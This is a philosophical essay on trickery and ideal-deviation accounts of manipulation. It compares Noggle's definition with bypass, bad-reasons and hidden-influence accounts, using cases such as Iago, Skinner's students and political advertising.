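# Trickery and ideal-deviation accounts of manipulation

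## What must an account of manipulation explain, and why might "bypassing reason" not be enough?

Trickery accounts of manipulation hold that to manipulate a person is to trick her into a faulty state of mind or a bad reason for acting. Faulty states include false beliefs, fear out of proportion to the danger, unwarranted guilt, and attention fixed on something irrelevant to her choice. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) set out an early version, on which there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and a manipulator tries to make another person's states fall short of them. Anne Barnhill published a revised definition along these lines in 2014, and both can be called "ideal-deviation accounts".

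Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) dates the earliest record of the English word "manipulation" in its psychological sense to 1828, and philosophers began to write papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of their theories into three rough families: bypass, trickery and pressure accounts. In this report, an influencer is someone who tries to change what another person, the target, thinks, feels or does. Bypass accounts treat manipulation as influence that goes around the target's reasoning or awareness. Pressure accounts treat it as pressure that makes refusing disadvantageous or unpleasant but does not amount to coercion.

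Bypass accounts are the most popular of these, and much of the case for trickery accounts rests on objections to them. Noggle, who criticizes bypass accounts in the encyclopedia's survey, defends a rival theory. But the criticism is easier to trust because Cohen, who thinks Noggle's theory fails too, finds much the same faults in bypass accounts.

### The tactics an account has to cover

The Stanford Encyclopedia starts from two invented people, Irving and Tonya. Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and the reasons he has given her have not changed her mind. He is unwilling to use force. What he might do next includes the following (flattery comes from Cohen's examples and red herrings from Noggle's):

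- Guilt trip: he makes her feel guilty for preferring her own plan.
- Flattery: he praises her to soften her objections.
- Red herring: he draws her attention to facts, perhaps true ones, that have nothing to do with the choice.
- Nagging: he asks again and again until she gives in.
- Gaslighting: he makes her doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his.

None of this is rational persuasion, which means giving someone reasons that she can weigh for herself. Irving has already tried that. It is not coercion either. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein understands coercion as the threatened or actual application of force, and observes that it is usually blunt and open, since a robber needs his victim to understand the threat. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, whom the encyclopedia quotes, say that a coercer offers incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person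 to resist them. Nagging is not that strong, because Tonya can resist it, though she may find it unpleasant.

Manipulation is "neither coercion nor rational persuasion", a description that goes back to Joel Rudinow's 1978 paper, one of the first on the subject. This is far too broad to be a definition, because a friendly pat on the shoulder is also neither. If all influence of this kind were manipulation, and manipulation were always wrong, argument would be the only acceptable way to influence people, which hardly anyone believes. An account of manipulation has to identify something Irving's tactics share that the pat on the shoulder lacks.

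A theory need not match every verdict on the list. Some of the verdicts depend on details. If Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, for example, Irving may not be manipulating her by making her feel guilty about it. A good theory might also give people reason to change their minds about one tactic or another. But a theory on which none of the five tactics is ever manipulation would not be a theory of manipulation.

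### Definition before judgement

The encyclopedia distinguishes two questions about manipulation. The identification question is how to tell which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always wrong, and what makes it wrong when it is. Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would merge these questions, though the definition is tempting because calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism.

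Sunstein also thinks we should define manipulation before asking when it is wrong, rather than assume that "manipulative" includes a moral judgment in its meaning, as "cruel" and "generous" do. A manipulative act might be good. For example, a doctor might manipulate a patient to spare her a serious risk to her health. Allen Wood, whom the encyclopedia quotes, adds a reason based on how moral arguments work. "Murder" means wrongful homicide, so nobody can use the word to find out whether a killing was wrong. If "manipulation" worked like that, two people who disagreed about an advertisement would have no neutral facts to point to.

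How we define manipulation affects how we explain its wrongness. Someone who defines it as hidden influence will look for the wrongness in the hiding, while someone who defines it as trickery will look for it in something close to deception. A definition can therefore explain why the word "manipulation" sounds like an accusation without making every case wrong by definition.

### Changing a mind and changing a situation

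The manipulation at issue here is the everyday kind, which influences what someone believes, wants, feels or attends to. Two other uses of the word are not relevant. Barnhill notes in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* that a government can manipulate its currency and a violinist her violin. Philosophers who write about free will also use the word for the wholesale reprogramming of a person's mind by brain surgery or magic.

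A harder boundary remains, and Rudinow's best-known example lies on it. A malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward feigns a suicide attempt. A policeman falls for it, brings him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act but has to admit him anyway, because the hospital's rules require it when a police officer asks.

Both do what the malingerer wants. He gave the policeman a false belief, but with the psychiatrist he arranged matters so that her rules worked for him, without giving her any false belief. The political scientist William Riker studied such moves in politics (gerrymandering, strategic voting, amendments designed to sink a bill) and described them as "structuring the world so you can win". Noggle, in 1996, hesitated to call such cases manipulation and thought "maneuvering" a better word. He compared maneuvering to herding cattle,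 where the herder closes off directions from outside, and manipulation to riding a horse, where the rider steers the animal itself.

The distinction between changing someone's situation and influencing their mind is harder to draw outside the hospital case. Suppose Irving threatens to end the friendship unless Tonya gives up her plan. He has removed her option of keeping both the plan and the friend, so by that test he has only changed her situation. Yet the threat works on her mind at least as directly as Iago works on Othello's in Shakespeare's play, when he leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspect his wife. Cohen objects that the two kinds of influence overlap and that ordinary speakers ignore the distinction anyway. He is right about ordinary speakers, most of whom would say that the malingerer manipulated the psychiatrist. There is still a good reason to set the psychiatrist's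 case aside, which is that a theory about faulty states of mind cannot apply to her when none of hers are faulty.

### Three strengths of bypassing

A natural account of manipulation is that it influences people by bypassing their capacity to weigh reasons. "Bypassing" can mean several things, and the account's plausibility depends on which is meant.

Read strictly, "bypassing reason" means that the target's reasoning plays no part at all. Gorin (2014) argues against bypass accounts in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* and illustrates this reading with philosophers' thought experiments, such as one in which a villain uses gadgets to directly control what happens in another man's brain. The popular example is subliminal advertising. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised a cinema's sales by flashing "Drink Coca Cola" and "Hungry? Eat popcorn" on the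 screen for a thirtieth of a second at a time. The draft paper *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* recounts that the study was a hoax, and later research on subliminal stimuli has given mixed results. But Australia, Britain and the United States all banned the practice within a few years, so people plainly thought it would be wrong if it worked.

Hypnosis and crude conditioning, at least as films portray them, belong here too. So does influence that triggers what the philosopher Eric Cave calls "non-concern motives". These are unconscious, whereas a person's "concerns" are the things she consciously favours. In his example, which Gorin takes up, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play. Halfway there, he triggers his companion's unconscious compulsion to check the stove, and they turn back and miss the opening, as he intended. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

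A more generous reading of "bypassing reason" requires only that the target not notice the influence. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, wanted to explain why the concept mattered to democratic theory. According to the encyclopedia, he held that manipulation is covert in that the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2018) develops this idea into the most influential bypass account today. It defines manipulation as hidden influence, and counts an influence as hidden if the target is not conscious of it and could not easily become so.

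The bypass approach is strongest in cases like one Gorin describes, in which a doctor does not want to give an expensive treatment to a ninety-year-old patient whom he expects to die of other causes within six months. She insists on having it. He could tell her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment, but he tells her instead that 10 per cent do not, and she decides against it. The two statements are true and equivalent. She reasons about the risk, but his choice of wording decides the outcome without her noticing. The hidden-influence account gives a simple explanation of why this looks like manipulation, and the same explanation covers priming and many other effects that work automatically and unnoticed.

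The widest reading of "bypassing reason" does not require secrecy. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On one interpretation, the manipulator brings something non-rational, such as a feeling or an association, into the target's deliberation, whether or not she can see him do it. This fits the idea that manipulation is the opposite of rational persuasion.

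Bypass accounts are also attractive because they tie manipulation to the loss of autonomy. On many theories, a person acts autonomously only if she can reflect on her motives and revise them, and she can't reflect on an influence she never notices. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* gives a strict version of this point, on which someone who instils a motive by conditioning deprives the target of the chance to accept or reject it for reasons. This would also help explain why a patient's consent seems worthless if her doctor manipulated her into it. But the connection may be looser than it looks. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that whether manipulative technology in fact reduces autonomy is an empirical question. Even so, a rival theory should explain why manipulation and lost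 autonomy so often go together.

### Why none of the three will do as a definition

Strict bypassing does not fit Irving's tactics, because Tonya deliberates under every one of them. She thinks about how guilty she feels, about the irrelevant fact he has put in front of her, or about how to make the nagging stop. In Gorin's counterexample, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture to win religious voters. He needs those voters to reason, because they have to take the quotations as a sign that he is like them and conclude that this is a reason to vote for him. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* states that planting false beliefs in someone, or getting her to give a consideration more weight than it deserves, does not bypass her rationality at all in the strict sense. Such a narrow sense does not harm the paper, whose subject is one particular kind of seduction.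 As a general definition, however, it would mean that Iago hardly manipulates Othello, even though he does both things to him for most of the play.

The hidden-influence account again includes the cases of Iago and the doctor, and it also covers gaslighting, but it has trouble with tactics that everyone can see. A person being guilt-tripped often knows exactly what is happening, and it is hard to nag someone without her noticing. Noggle made this point against "behind the back" definitions in 1996, arguing that a person may be quite aware that someone is tempting her or playing on her emotions and still be swayed.

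Some defenders answer that the influencer's intention must be hidden. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions other than their real ones. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the whole household knows what the teenager intends. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but the teenager does not need deniability either.

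A bolder reply is that nagging is a form of pressure, and that people who call it manipulation are speaking loosely. This reply has some force. Nagging also seems to involve no trick, which makes it awkward for trickery accounts too, so it can't settle the contest between the two families. Guilt trips are better evidence. Suppose Tonya knows that Irving is trying to make her feel guilty, but still feels far more guilt than missing his party could justify. A defender of hidden influence might say that something is still hidden from her, because she doesn't see that her guilt is excessive. That may be right, but then the excess is what makes the guilt trip manipulative, which is the trickery theorist's explanation.

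The widest account can explain open guilt trips, because guilt can move a person without giving her a new reason. But it also covers many influences that aren't manipulative. Someone who dresses well for a job interview hopes to make a good impression, though one good suit is very little evidence of what he will be like to work with. He influences the interviewers by non-rational means, and nobody would call it manipulation. Cohen points out that wearing whatever one felt like would be silly, and possibly rude. He also mentions smiling at a clerk on reaching the counter, and laughing at a friend's joke to show that one is no longer angry. Appeals to the Golden Rule also work partly through feeling, because they ask listeners to imagine being on the receiving end.

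Cohen extends the objection to all speech. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, depending on the speaker's manner. If every part of speech other than argument bypasses reason, then all speech is manipulation. This argument is a little hasty, because tone of voice tells the listener what the speaker means, and she can reason about that. It is harder to give the same reply to the example of the interview suit.

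Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are the most instructive and most disputed of these examples. They show frightening pictures of disease to people, most of whom already know that smoking causes it. The encyclopedia, following the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, describes them as not obviously manipulative even when they add no new information. Sunstein lists them among the cases that a definition of manipulation should classify, alongside a campaign advertisement that sets ugly photographs of an opponent to terrifying music. The widest bypass account doesn't distinguish between the two, since both work by fear and therefore count as manipulation.

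Even if we accept that result and call manipulation morally neutral, the account gives no way to explain why the warnings are harmless manipulation and the advertisement is wrongful.

The more promising repair is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Fear of a real danger is a sensible response to it, and a picture that makes a smoker properly afraid of lung disease may help her take in what she already knew. On this view, an appeal to apt emotion is rational persuasion, so the warnings don't count as manipulation. But the bypass theorist must then say which emotions are apt. The same photograph on a packet of harmless sweets would frighten people by the same route, and just as openly, though they would have nothing to fear. Telling the two packets apart requires a standard for when fear fits its object, and once the theorist has that standard, it no longer matters much whether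 the fear bypassed anyone's reasoning. Gorin would add the converse problem, since he thinks a manipulator can work entirely through good reasons.

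## What does it mean to make someone fall short of an ideal?

Noggle opened his 1996 paper with eight cases he took to be manipulation and asked what they have in common. Some are plainly deceptive. A swindler poses as a policeman to get a woman's savings, and a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money pays its administrators. Others do not look like deception. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry. Students train a lecturer to walk towards the door by paying attention only when he steps that way. These last two cases suggest that manipulation doesn't always involve deception. Noggle suspected that philosophers had neglected manipulation because they assumed it does, so that an account of deception would cover both.

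Noggle noticed that in many of these cases, someone leads the victim astray. On his account, a manipulator acts as though a person were a machine that he could control by adjusting its "psychological levers". The three main levers are belief, desire and emotion. Each has ideal settings, which are the norms that people try to live up to in what they believe, want and feel. Noggle defines manipulative action as the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of these ideals.

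Manipulative action is an attempt, so a manipulator who fails has still acted manipulatively. Noggle specifies in a footnote that the manipulator tries to make the target fall further short of the ideals than she already does. Few people have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions to begin with, and without this qualification it would be unclear how anyone could manipulate a person who was already confused or furious.

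### Beliefs

The simplest ideal is that beliefs should be true. Noggle's swindler tells his victim that he is a police officer trying to catch a dishonest bank teller, asks her to withdraw her life savings, and then disappears with the money. Her reasoning may be good, since helping the police catch a thief is sensible, but it starts from a falsehood that he gave her. This is ordinary lying, and Noggle counts it as manipulation, so on his account deception is one kind of manipulation among others.

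Attention also has an ideal, which is that a person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to her situation. An influencer can work against this ideal by raising red herrings, which may be true, or by flooding someone with so many irrelevant facts that she loses sight of the relevant ones. He can also deliberately leave out something relevant, as the charity does.

Iago's insinuations show how much a manipulator can do this way. He hints that something is going on between Othello's wife, Desdemona, and his lieutenant, Cassio. Once Othello is suspicious, he starts to treat as evidence things that he would normally not have thought twice about, such as a handkerchief of hers that turns up in Cassio's possession. Iago then draws his attention to those of his existing beliefs that support the suspicion, although Iago knows that they are false. Othello ends up convinced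 that Desdemona is unfaithful, and in Noggle's telling Iago never had to lie outright. (Shakespeare's Iago does tell some outright lies, but the hints do much of the work.)

Noggle sometimes treats truth and relevance together. In his doctoral thesis, *Manipulation and Influence*, Dunstan (2023) defends a version of Noggle's account but prefers to separate the two. He argues that a false belief misleads a person whatever she is doing, while relevance depends on the situation. Separating them also makes it easier to see what is wrong with a factually true red herring, which violates only the ideal of attention.

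### Desires

A person's desires should match her own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. This ideal does not require her to want what is good, or even what is good for her. A woman who believes she has most reason to take revenge, and who wants revenge above all, meets it.

Satan's temptation of Christ is an attempt to break the match between what Christ wants most and what he believes he has most reason to do, which is to go on fasting. Satan points out how hungry Christ is, and that he has the power to make bread out of stones. Both things are true, and Christ presumably knew them already. Satan can succeed without changing Christ's mind about the fast if he makes the desire to eat stronger than the desire to continue. Noggle calls the resulting mismatch "motivational akrasia". Akrasia, a Greek word often translated as "weakness of will", means acting against one's own judgement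 of what one has most reason to do.

Conditioning can also produce this mismatch. In Noggle's story, the students of the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly conspired to look attentive only when he stepped towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle holds that conditioning can create a desire without creating any belief that there is a reason to act on it, so Skinner wants to be near the door but could not say why.

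Noggle adds that Skinner may have come to believe his lectures were clearer or more interesting the closer he stood to the door. If so, the students gave him a false belief, and their trick was more like the swindler's. They still manipulated him, but by adjusting a different lever.

### Emotions

Emotions should fit the facts. Noggle writes that, as a general rule, when someone wants something to be the case, joy and hope are appropriate if they believe that it is or probably is, and fear and anger are appropriate if they believe that it isn't or probably isn't. The beliefs behind the emotion should also be true. Othello's jealousy falls short because Desdemona is faithful to him.

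Each emotion also has its own narrower conditions for being appropriate. In one case, Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, and Mary is forced to cancel. Peter was looking forward to it, so some sadness or regret is appropriate. Paul secretly dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her for cancelling. Anger would be appropriate if she had let them down, but she had no choice. Paul is therefore trying to produce an emotion that does not fit, which makes him manipulative on Noggle's account.

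Dunstan thinks that this ideal is practically the same as the ideal of truth, because an inappropriate emotion rests on a false belief that the manipulator has induced. He is right about Othello, but Peter's case is less obvious. Paul might just sigh "typical Mary" in the right tone, without getting Peter to believe anything definite about her. Peter might then agree, if asked, that she couldn't have helped it, and still be angry. Dunstan himself mentions people who are terrified of harmless spiders and think their fear irrational. If an emotion can be inappropriate even when the related beliefs are true, then an account with only the ideal of truth would miss some manipulation.

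The remaining ideal is that emotions should make things stand out only as far as those things are relevant. Noggle takes from Ronald de Sousa's *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) the idea that emotions make certain things conspicuous, as when fear makes us notice an approaching tornado. In Noggle's example of manipulation, Jill is worried that her employer may be about to lay off many staff. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to spend the holidays with, Jack brings up her job to make her anxious, hoping that he can then bully her into visiting his family.

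Everything Jack says may be true, and Jill's fear may be no greater than the risk deserves. On another evening, reminding her of the lay-offs could be good advice. Jack is manipulating her because he revives the fear while she is making a decision about the holidays, so that an irrelevant matter fills her mind. The ideal of attention for emotions overlaps heavily with the one for beliefs, and Noggle could perhaps have merged the two and still covered the same cases. But the emotional version explains why Jack needs Jill to feel afraid, when merely mentioning the lay-offs might have had no effect. Noggle uses the same ideal to explain why sulking is manipulative, a much more disputed case.

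### Which way the influence pushes

Noggle does not put his definition into symbols, but a semi-formal reconstruction makes it easier to test. Let *i* be the state that the influencer thinks would be ideal for the target. (Taking the influencer's view of the ideal as the standard is Noggle's choice, and other trickery theorists reject it.) Let *s₀* be the state he believes she is in now, *s₁* the state he means to leave her in, and *d* the distance between a state and the ideal. Then:

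*An influencer acts manipulatively towards a target if and only if he acts with the intention of bringing about s₁, where d(s₁, i) > d(s₀, i).*

Noggle's own remarks about Smith, who makes Jones very angry, fit this closely. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, Noggle writes, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks it is rational for Jones to be (*i*), how angry he thinks Jones already is (*s₀*), and what effect he expects to have on him (*s₁*). Suppose we could measure anger from 0 to 10, and Smith thinks that what happened to Jones deserves a 4. If Smith believes Jones is at 2, he is manipulating him if he tries to bring him up to 8, but not if he tries to bring him up to 4. Someone who hears only what Smith says to Jones may be unable to tell which he is doing.

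The reconstruction seems to give the wrong result in one case. Suppose Smith tries to raise Jones's anger from 2 to 5. Jones would then be closer to the ideal than before, so Smith would not count as manipulative, even though he is deliberately making Jones angrier than he thinks Jones should be. The best repair is probably to treat the influence as having two stages. Smith first raises Jones's anger to the right level and then pushes it past that level, and only the second stage makes him a manipulator.

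In another footnote, Noggle considers an influencer who puts someone into a non-ideal state as a step towards an ideal one. He thinks this may sometimes be permissible but still counts it as manipulation, which supports judging influence stage by stage. The same approach helps when an influencer improves one state by damaging another. A friend might tell a complacent smoker an invented story about a neighbour's death to make her as afraid of lung disease as she ought to be. If we judge each state separately, he has manipulated her by giving her a false belief, even though he has brought her fear closer to the ideal.

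It is also unclear how much of this the influencer has to intend. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which argues against the trickery account, Klenk asks whether a manipulator must aim at a faulty state as such, or only at a particular state that happens to be faulty. The reconstruction requires something in between, that the influencer aim at a particular state and believe it is further from the ideal. Paul wants Peter to be angry, and would be just as pleased if Mary deserved the anger. The swindler wants his victim to believe his story, but does not value its falsehood in itself. Very few people would count as manipulators if they had to want the fault for its own sake. Noggle's definition of lying also suggests this, because his liar asserts something he does not believe in order to get someone else to believe it, and need not care about falsehood as such.

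The influencer also needs no further purpose. Dunstan imagines a prisoner who lies to his guards about where fights have broken out, simply because he enjoys manipulating people who have power over him. He wants nothing else from the guards, but trying to give them false beliefs is enough to make this manipulation.

### Non-rational counselling

If manipulation depends on the direction of the change, the same method can be manipulative on one occasion and innocent on another. In Noggle's main example, someone vividly describes the plight of starving children in Rwanda to make a listener sad enough to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it morally deserves. The speaker is working on the listener's feelings and may not be telling her anything new. But he is trying to bring her closer to what he takes to be the ideal, so Noggle calls such influence "non-rational counselling" rather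 than manipulation.

Now suppose a fundraiser gives the same description, word for word, to a woman he thinks already cares about the children as much as she should. He wants her to feel so guilty that she gives away money she needs for rent. He is playing on her emotions, and on Noggle's account he is manipulating her.

A psychologist may use conditioning to give a patient desires that match what the patient already believes he has reason to do. For instance, she might help a man who wants to visit his daughter abroad stop dreading the flight. Skinner's students also used conditioning, but the desire they gave Skinner didn't match anything he believed he had reason to do.

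This kind of standard seemed necessary in the case of the frightening photographs on cigarettes and on harmless sweets. A health official who thinks smokers do not fear lung disease enough is counselling them when he puts the photograph on the packet. Someone who put it on sweets he knew to be harmless would be trying to create a fear he himself thought groundless.

The results are more contentious in politics. Noggle (2021) observes in *Manipulation in Politics* that Churchill designed many of his wartime speeches to stir the emotions, and that it would be implausible to call them manipulative for that reason. People often do call the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign manipulative. It shows a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice insinuates that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. Under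 Noggle's 1996 definition, viewers can't tell from the film alone whether it was manipulative, because that depends on what its makers believed. If they sincerely thought that voters should be much more afraid of Goldwater, they were counselling the voters, however crudely. Anyone who feels sure of the answer from the film alone will think that the definition leaves something out.

### Why a list of techniques will not do

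Noggle argues that we cannot identify manipulation by listing techniques such as conditioning, temptation, red herrings and playing on emotions. If a technique were inherently manipulative, every use of it would be manipulation. But conditioning can be behaviour therapy, stirring someone's feelings can be moral persuasion, and directing her attention can remind her of important facts. A list of techniques therefore could not distinguish a therapist who uses conditioning from Skinner's students, who used it to manipulate.

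More careful entries, such as "conditioning a person against her own judgement", would make the list get the cases right, but only by writing the direction of the change into each entry. Noggle's definition would then explain what the entries had in common. The same goes for words that seem to name inherently manipulative techniques. Gaslighting makes someone doubt her own judgement, but so does persuading a drunk friend that he can't judge whether he is fit to drive. Nobody would call that gaslighting, because the friend has good reason to doubt himself.

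The argument is strong against lists, but it does not show that only direction matters. Suppose Skinner had long believed he ought to stand nearer the door, because the students on that side couldn't hear him, but had never got round to it. His students secretly condition him to do so. His desire now matches his judgement, so by Noggle's test they have not manipulated him, though many people would say they had.

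The philosopher Greenspan describes a similar real case. A student reported that he got a well-known writer on free will to direct his lectures towards him by showing what he took to be characteristically British signs of comprehension. Greenspan finds this unobjectionable in itself, and thinks the lecturer was not exactly deceived, although he didn't know that anyone was plotting to control his behaviour. In more serious cases, she argues, people could reasonably resent such a hidden plot, even if they generally shared its purpose.

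Noggle can reply that influence can be wrong in ways other than being manipulative. He says himself that a counsellor may be pushy or cruel, or may fail to respect someone's right to reject her advice. But this reply implies that Skinner resents something other than manipulation in my variation, whereas a hidden-influence account can explain his resentment as a response to manipulation.

### Misleading people and giving them bad reasons

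The idea that manipulation is a broader kind of trickery than deception predates Noggle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to a 1980 paper by Vance Kasten. On Kasten's definition, manipulation occurs when what a person does differs in kind from what she intends to do because someone has misled her. The swindler's victim fits this definition because she intends to help the police but hands her savings to a thief. Kasten did not limit misleading to false beliefs, and some of his examples involve inappropriate guilt. But his definition requires manipulation to succeed, so Satan's failed temptation of Christ would not qualify. He also does not explain what it is to mislead someone into a feeling, which Noggle's ideals for emotion are meant to explain.

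In a 1995 paper on politics, Claudia Mills defined manipulation as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. The manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it works. Dunstan discusses two of her examples from election campaigns. In one, a candidate exaggerates the economic decline that will follow if his rival wins. In the other, a politician boasts that his government passed a law that has since become popular, but leaves out that he lobbied against it.

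Noggle acknowledges a large debt to Mills and thinks their accounts are parallel, or nearly so, where beliefs are concerned. He objects that hers misses some cases in which the manipulator changes a desire or an emotion without trying to persuade anyone of anything. He does not say which cases, but that of Skinner's students must be among them, since they offer him no reason, good or bad, for standing in the hallway. Jack's case is probably another. He does not present the lay-offs as a reason to visit his parents, and if he did, Jill would see at once that they were not one. Noggle remarks that such manipulation is frustrating partly because the manipulator has stopped offering reasons altogether.

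By 2021 Noggle put less weight on this difference and described his own view as a version of the bad-reasons approach, because getting someone to act on a false belief, an excessive emotion or an irrational desire is "tantamount to" getting her to act on a bad reason. This description fits Peter, who would be treating a cancelled picnic as a reason to think less of Mary, but it fits Skinner less well because he does not seem to be treating anything as a reason. The 1996 criticism therefore still has some force in Skinner's case. According to Klenk, Mills had also changed her position by 2014, widening her account to match Noggle's.

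The political theorist Keith Dowding instead asked what honest persuasion requires. Noggle's 2021 article sets out four conditions from two of Dowding's papers. The persuader must offer the reasons that convince him, and he must be trying to reach the truth or a real agreement together with his listener. If he appeals to an emotion, the same thing must arouse it in both of them, and he must really feel the emotion he expresses. Noggle gives the example of a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party. If he tries to make voters share his fear by presenting immigrants as potential criminals, he fails Dowding's test, even though he and the voters both fear immigration.

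Dowding meant his conditions to guarantee that an attempt at persuasion is not manipulative. He did not claim that everyone who breaks one of them is a manipulator, and that claim would be hard to defend. For example, a surgeon may want a careless patient to fear an infection that does not frighten the surgeon, who is not at risk. The surgeon thinks the fear fits the patient's situation, so on Noggle's account he is a counsellor.

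Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, have since proposed two conditions, Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, as a full test of whether influence is manipulative. They object that many philosophical accounts of manipulation leave out how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. Noggle avoids the simplest form of this objection in his footnote, because someone far from the ideal can still move closer to it or further away.

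## Whose ideals count, and does every departure from them count?

Suppose Paul sincerely believes that Mary let everyone down by cancelling the picnic, while Peter believes she did nothing wrong. If Paul tries to make Peter angry with her, whether this is manipulation depends on whose opinion of Mary sets the ideal. Noggle admits that such disagreements are common. Nobody has a procedure for determining which facts are relevant to a decision, and reasonable people can differ over whether a situation calls for anger or just annoyance, or for shame or just regret.

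Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition is almost right but too broad, because some ways of making a person fall short of an ideal, such as drugging her, are not manipulation. In her 2012 draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, she revises the definition as she works through a series of cases.

### Three possible standards

Noggle considers three standards for whose ideals count. On an objective standard, the correct ideals count, whatever anyone thinks of them. On a target-relative standard, the target's view of what would be ideal for her counts. On an influencer-relative standard, which Noggle chooses, the influencer's view of what would be ideal for the target counts.

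Whether an act counts as manipulation can depend on whose ideals set the standard, as a case in one of Noggle's footnotes shows. Two people competing for the affection of a third are at dinner with that person. One is a noted chemist with an annoying habit of ruminating about work at the table. The rival mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing it will start the chemist ruminating. The chemist may think the finding highly relevant and be grateful to hear about it, so on a target-relative standard this is not manipulation. Noggle thinks it is, because the rival is trying to distract the chemist from the person they both want to impress, who the rival thinks should have the chemist's attention.

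The target-relative standard also fails to cover some of the people who are easiest to exploit. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, mentions irrationally submissive and guilt-ridden people. If a wife believes she ought to feel terrible whenever she disagrees with her husband, he can make her feel terrible without moving her away from any ideal she accepts.

Noggle's first argument for the influencer-relative standard is a parallel with lying. A liar says what she does not believe, whether or not it is true. Noggle thinks that manipulating someone by direct deception should amount to the same thing as lying to him. If the test were truth instead, a person who sincerely said something false could count as a manipulator, and a liar who accidentally said something true might not. He then extends the standard from beliefs to desires and emotions for the sake of symmetry.

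The extension is the weaker part of the argument. Werner points out that a liar goes against her own view of the facts, whereas the ideals that matter in manipulation concern another person's state of mind. Paul only has to know what he believes to know that he is lying, but to know whether he is manipulating Peter, he has to form an opinion about how Peter should feel, which he can do carefully, carelessly or selfishly. Jason Hanna, who defended an objective standard in a 2015 paper, rejects the parallel outright, arguing that lying and manipulation do not belong to the same family of concepts.

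The second argument is that people should be able to tell when they are manipulating someone. An influencer may not know what the target considers ideal, or what is really appropriate, but she knows what she herself thinks would be ideal for him. Noggle adds that it makes little sense to prohibit manipulation if people cannot tell when they are doing it.

This is a good reason not to blame people for manipulation they could not have recognized, but it isn't clear that it should settle what manipulation is. We can break a promise without realizing it, for instance by misremembering the date, so what we promised doesn't depend on what we remember. Werner, following Kate Manne, notes that the influencer-relative standard also creates the opposite problem. If manipulation depends on the influencer's private opinions, other people, including the target, can hardly ever know that it has taken place.

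Noggle accepted this in 1996. He concluded that we should teach people to examine their intentions and feel guilty when they manipulate others, rather than set up a system of blame and punishment. He says that friends and family may know a person well enough to judge her, but that they usually have better ways than blame to stop her from manipulating them.

### The sincere racist and the sincere advertiser

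Noggle discusses a racist who tries to stir up other people's racial fears. If the racist sincerely thinks they ought to have these fears, he is trying to move them towards what he takes to be their ideal condition, so he is not manipulating them. Noggle does not mean this as a defence. He thinks sincere racism might even be worse than the manipulation of someone who only pretends to be a racist, because the sincere racist holds the beliefs.

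The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested to Noggle a similar case as a counterexample, in which an advertiser uses non-rational persuasion but sincerely believes in what he is doing. One of Noggle's original eight cases was a car advertisement that creates the impression that owning the car will make a man the epitome of youth and sex appeal. Noggle says that an advertiser who believes this is not a manipulator, just as an eccentric who believes and preaches that the earth is flat is not a liar. He suspects that few such advertisers exist.

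Noggle's verdict is easier to accept for the racist than for the advertiser. We can still call the racist a racist, which is a worse accusation than the charge of manipulation that Noggle withdraws. There is no equally obvious word for what the sincere advertiser does wrong. Yet if his film works, the viewer buys a car for the same poor reason as he would if the advertiser were cynical.

Werner changes the racist case to make Noggle's verdict harder to accept. A school principal speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from a group he considers inferior. He means to deepen her insecurity, because he sincerely thinks that she should ideally fear his own group and know her place. In a further version, he also wants to stop her from thinking clearly, since he believes she should simply obey. Hanna treats using a tone of voice to deter someone from thinking for herself as a paradigm case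 of manipulation. Yet on an influencer-relative standard, the principal may not be manipulating the student.

Werner then imagines a man called Egon, who values only the satisfaction of his own desires and thinks that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies, flatters and plays on people's emotions whenever it helps him. By the influencer-relative standard, he can never manipulate anyone to serve himself, because he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal for them. Egon is an unusual case, but Werner thinks he matters because many people have a milder form of his bias. The more selfishly a person thinks about what is good for others, the less often he will count as a manipulator by this standard, and most of us would expect the reverse.

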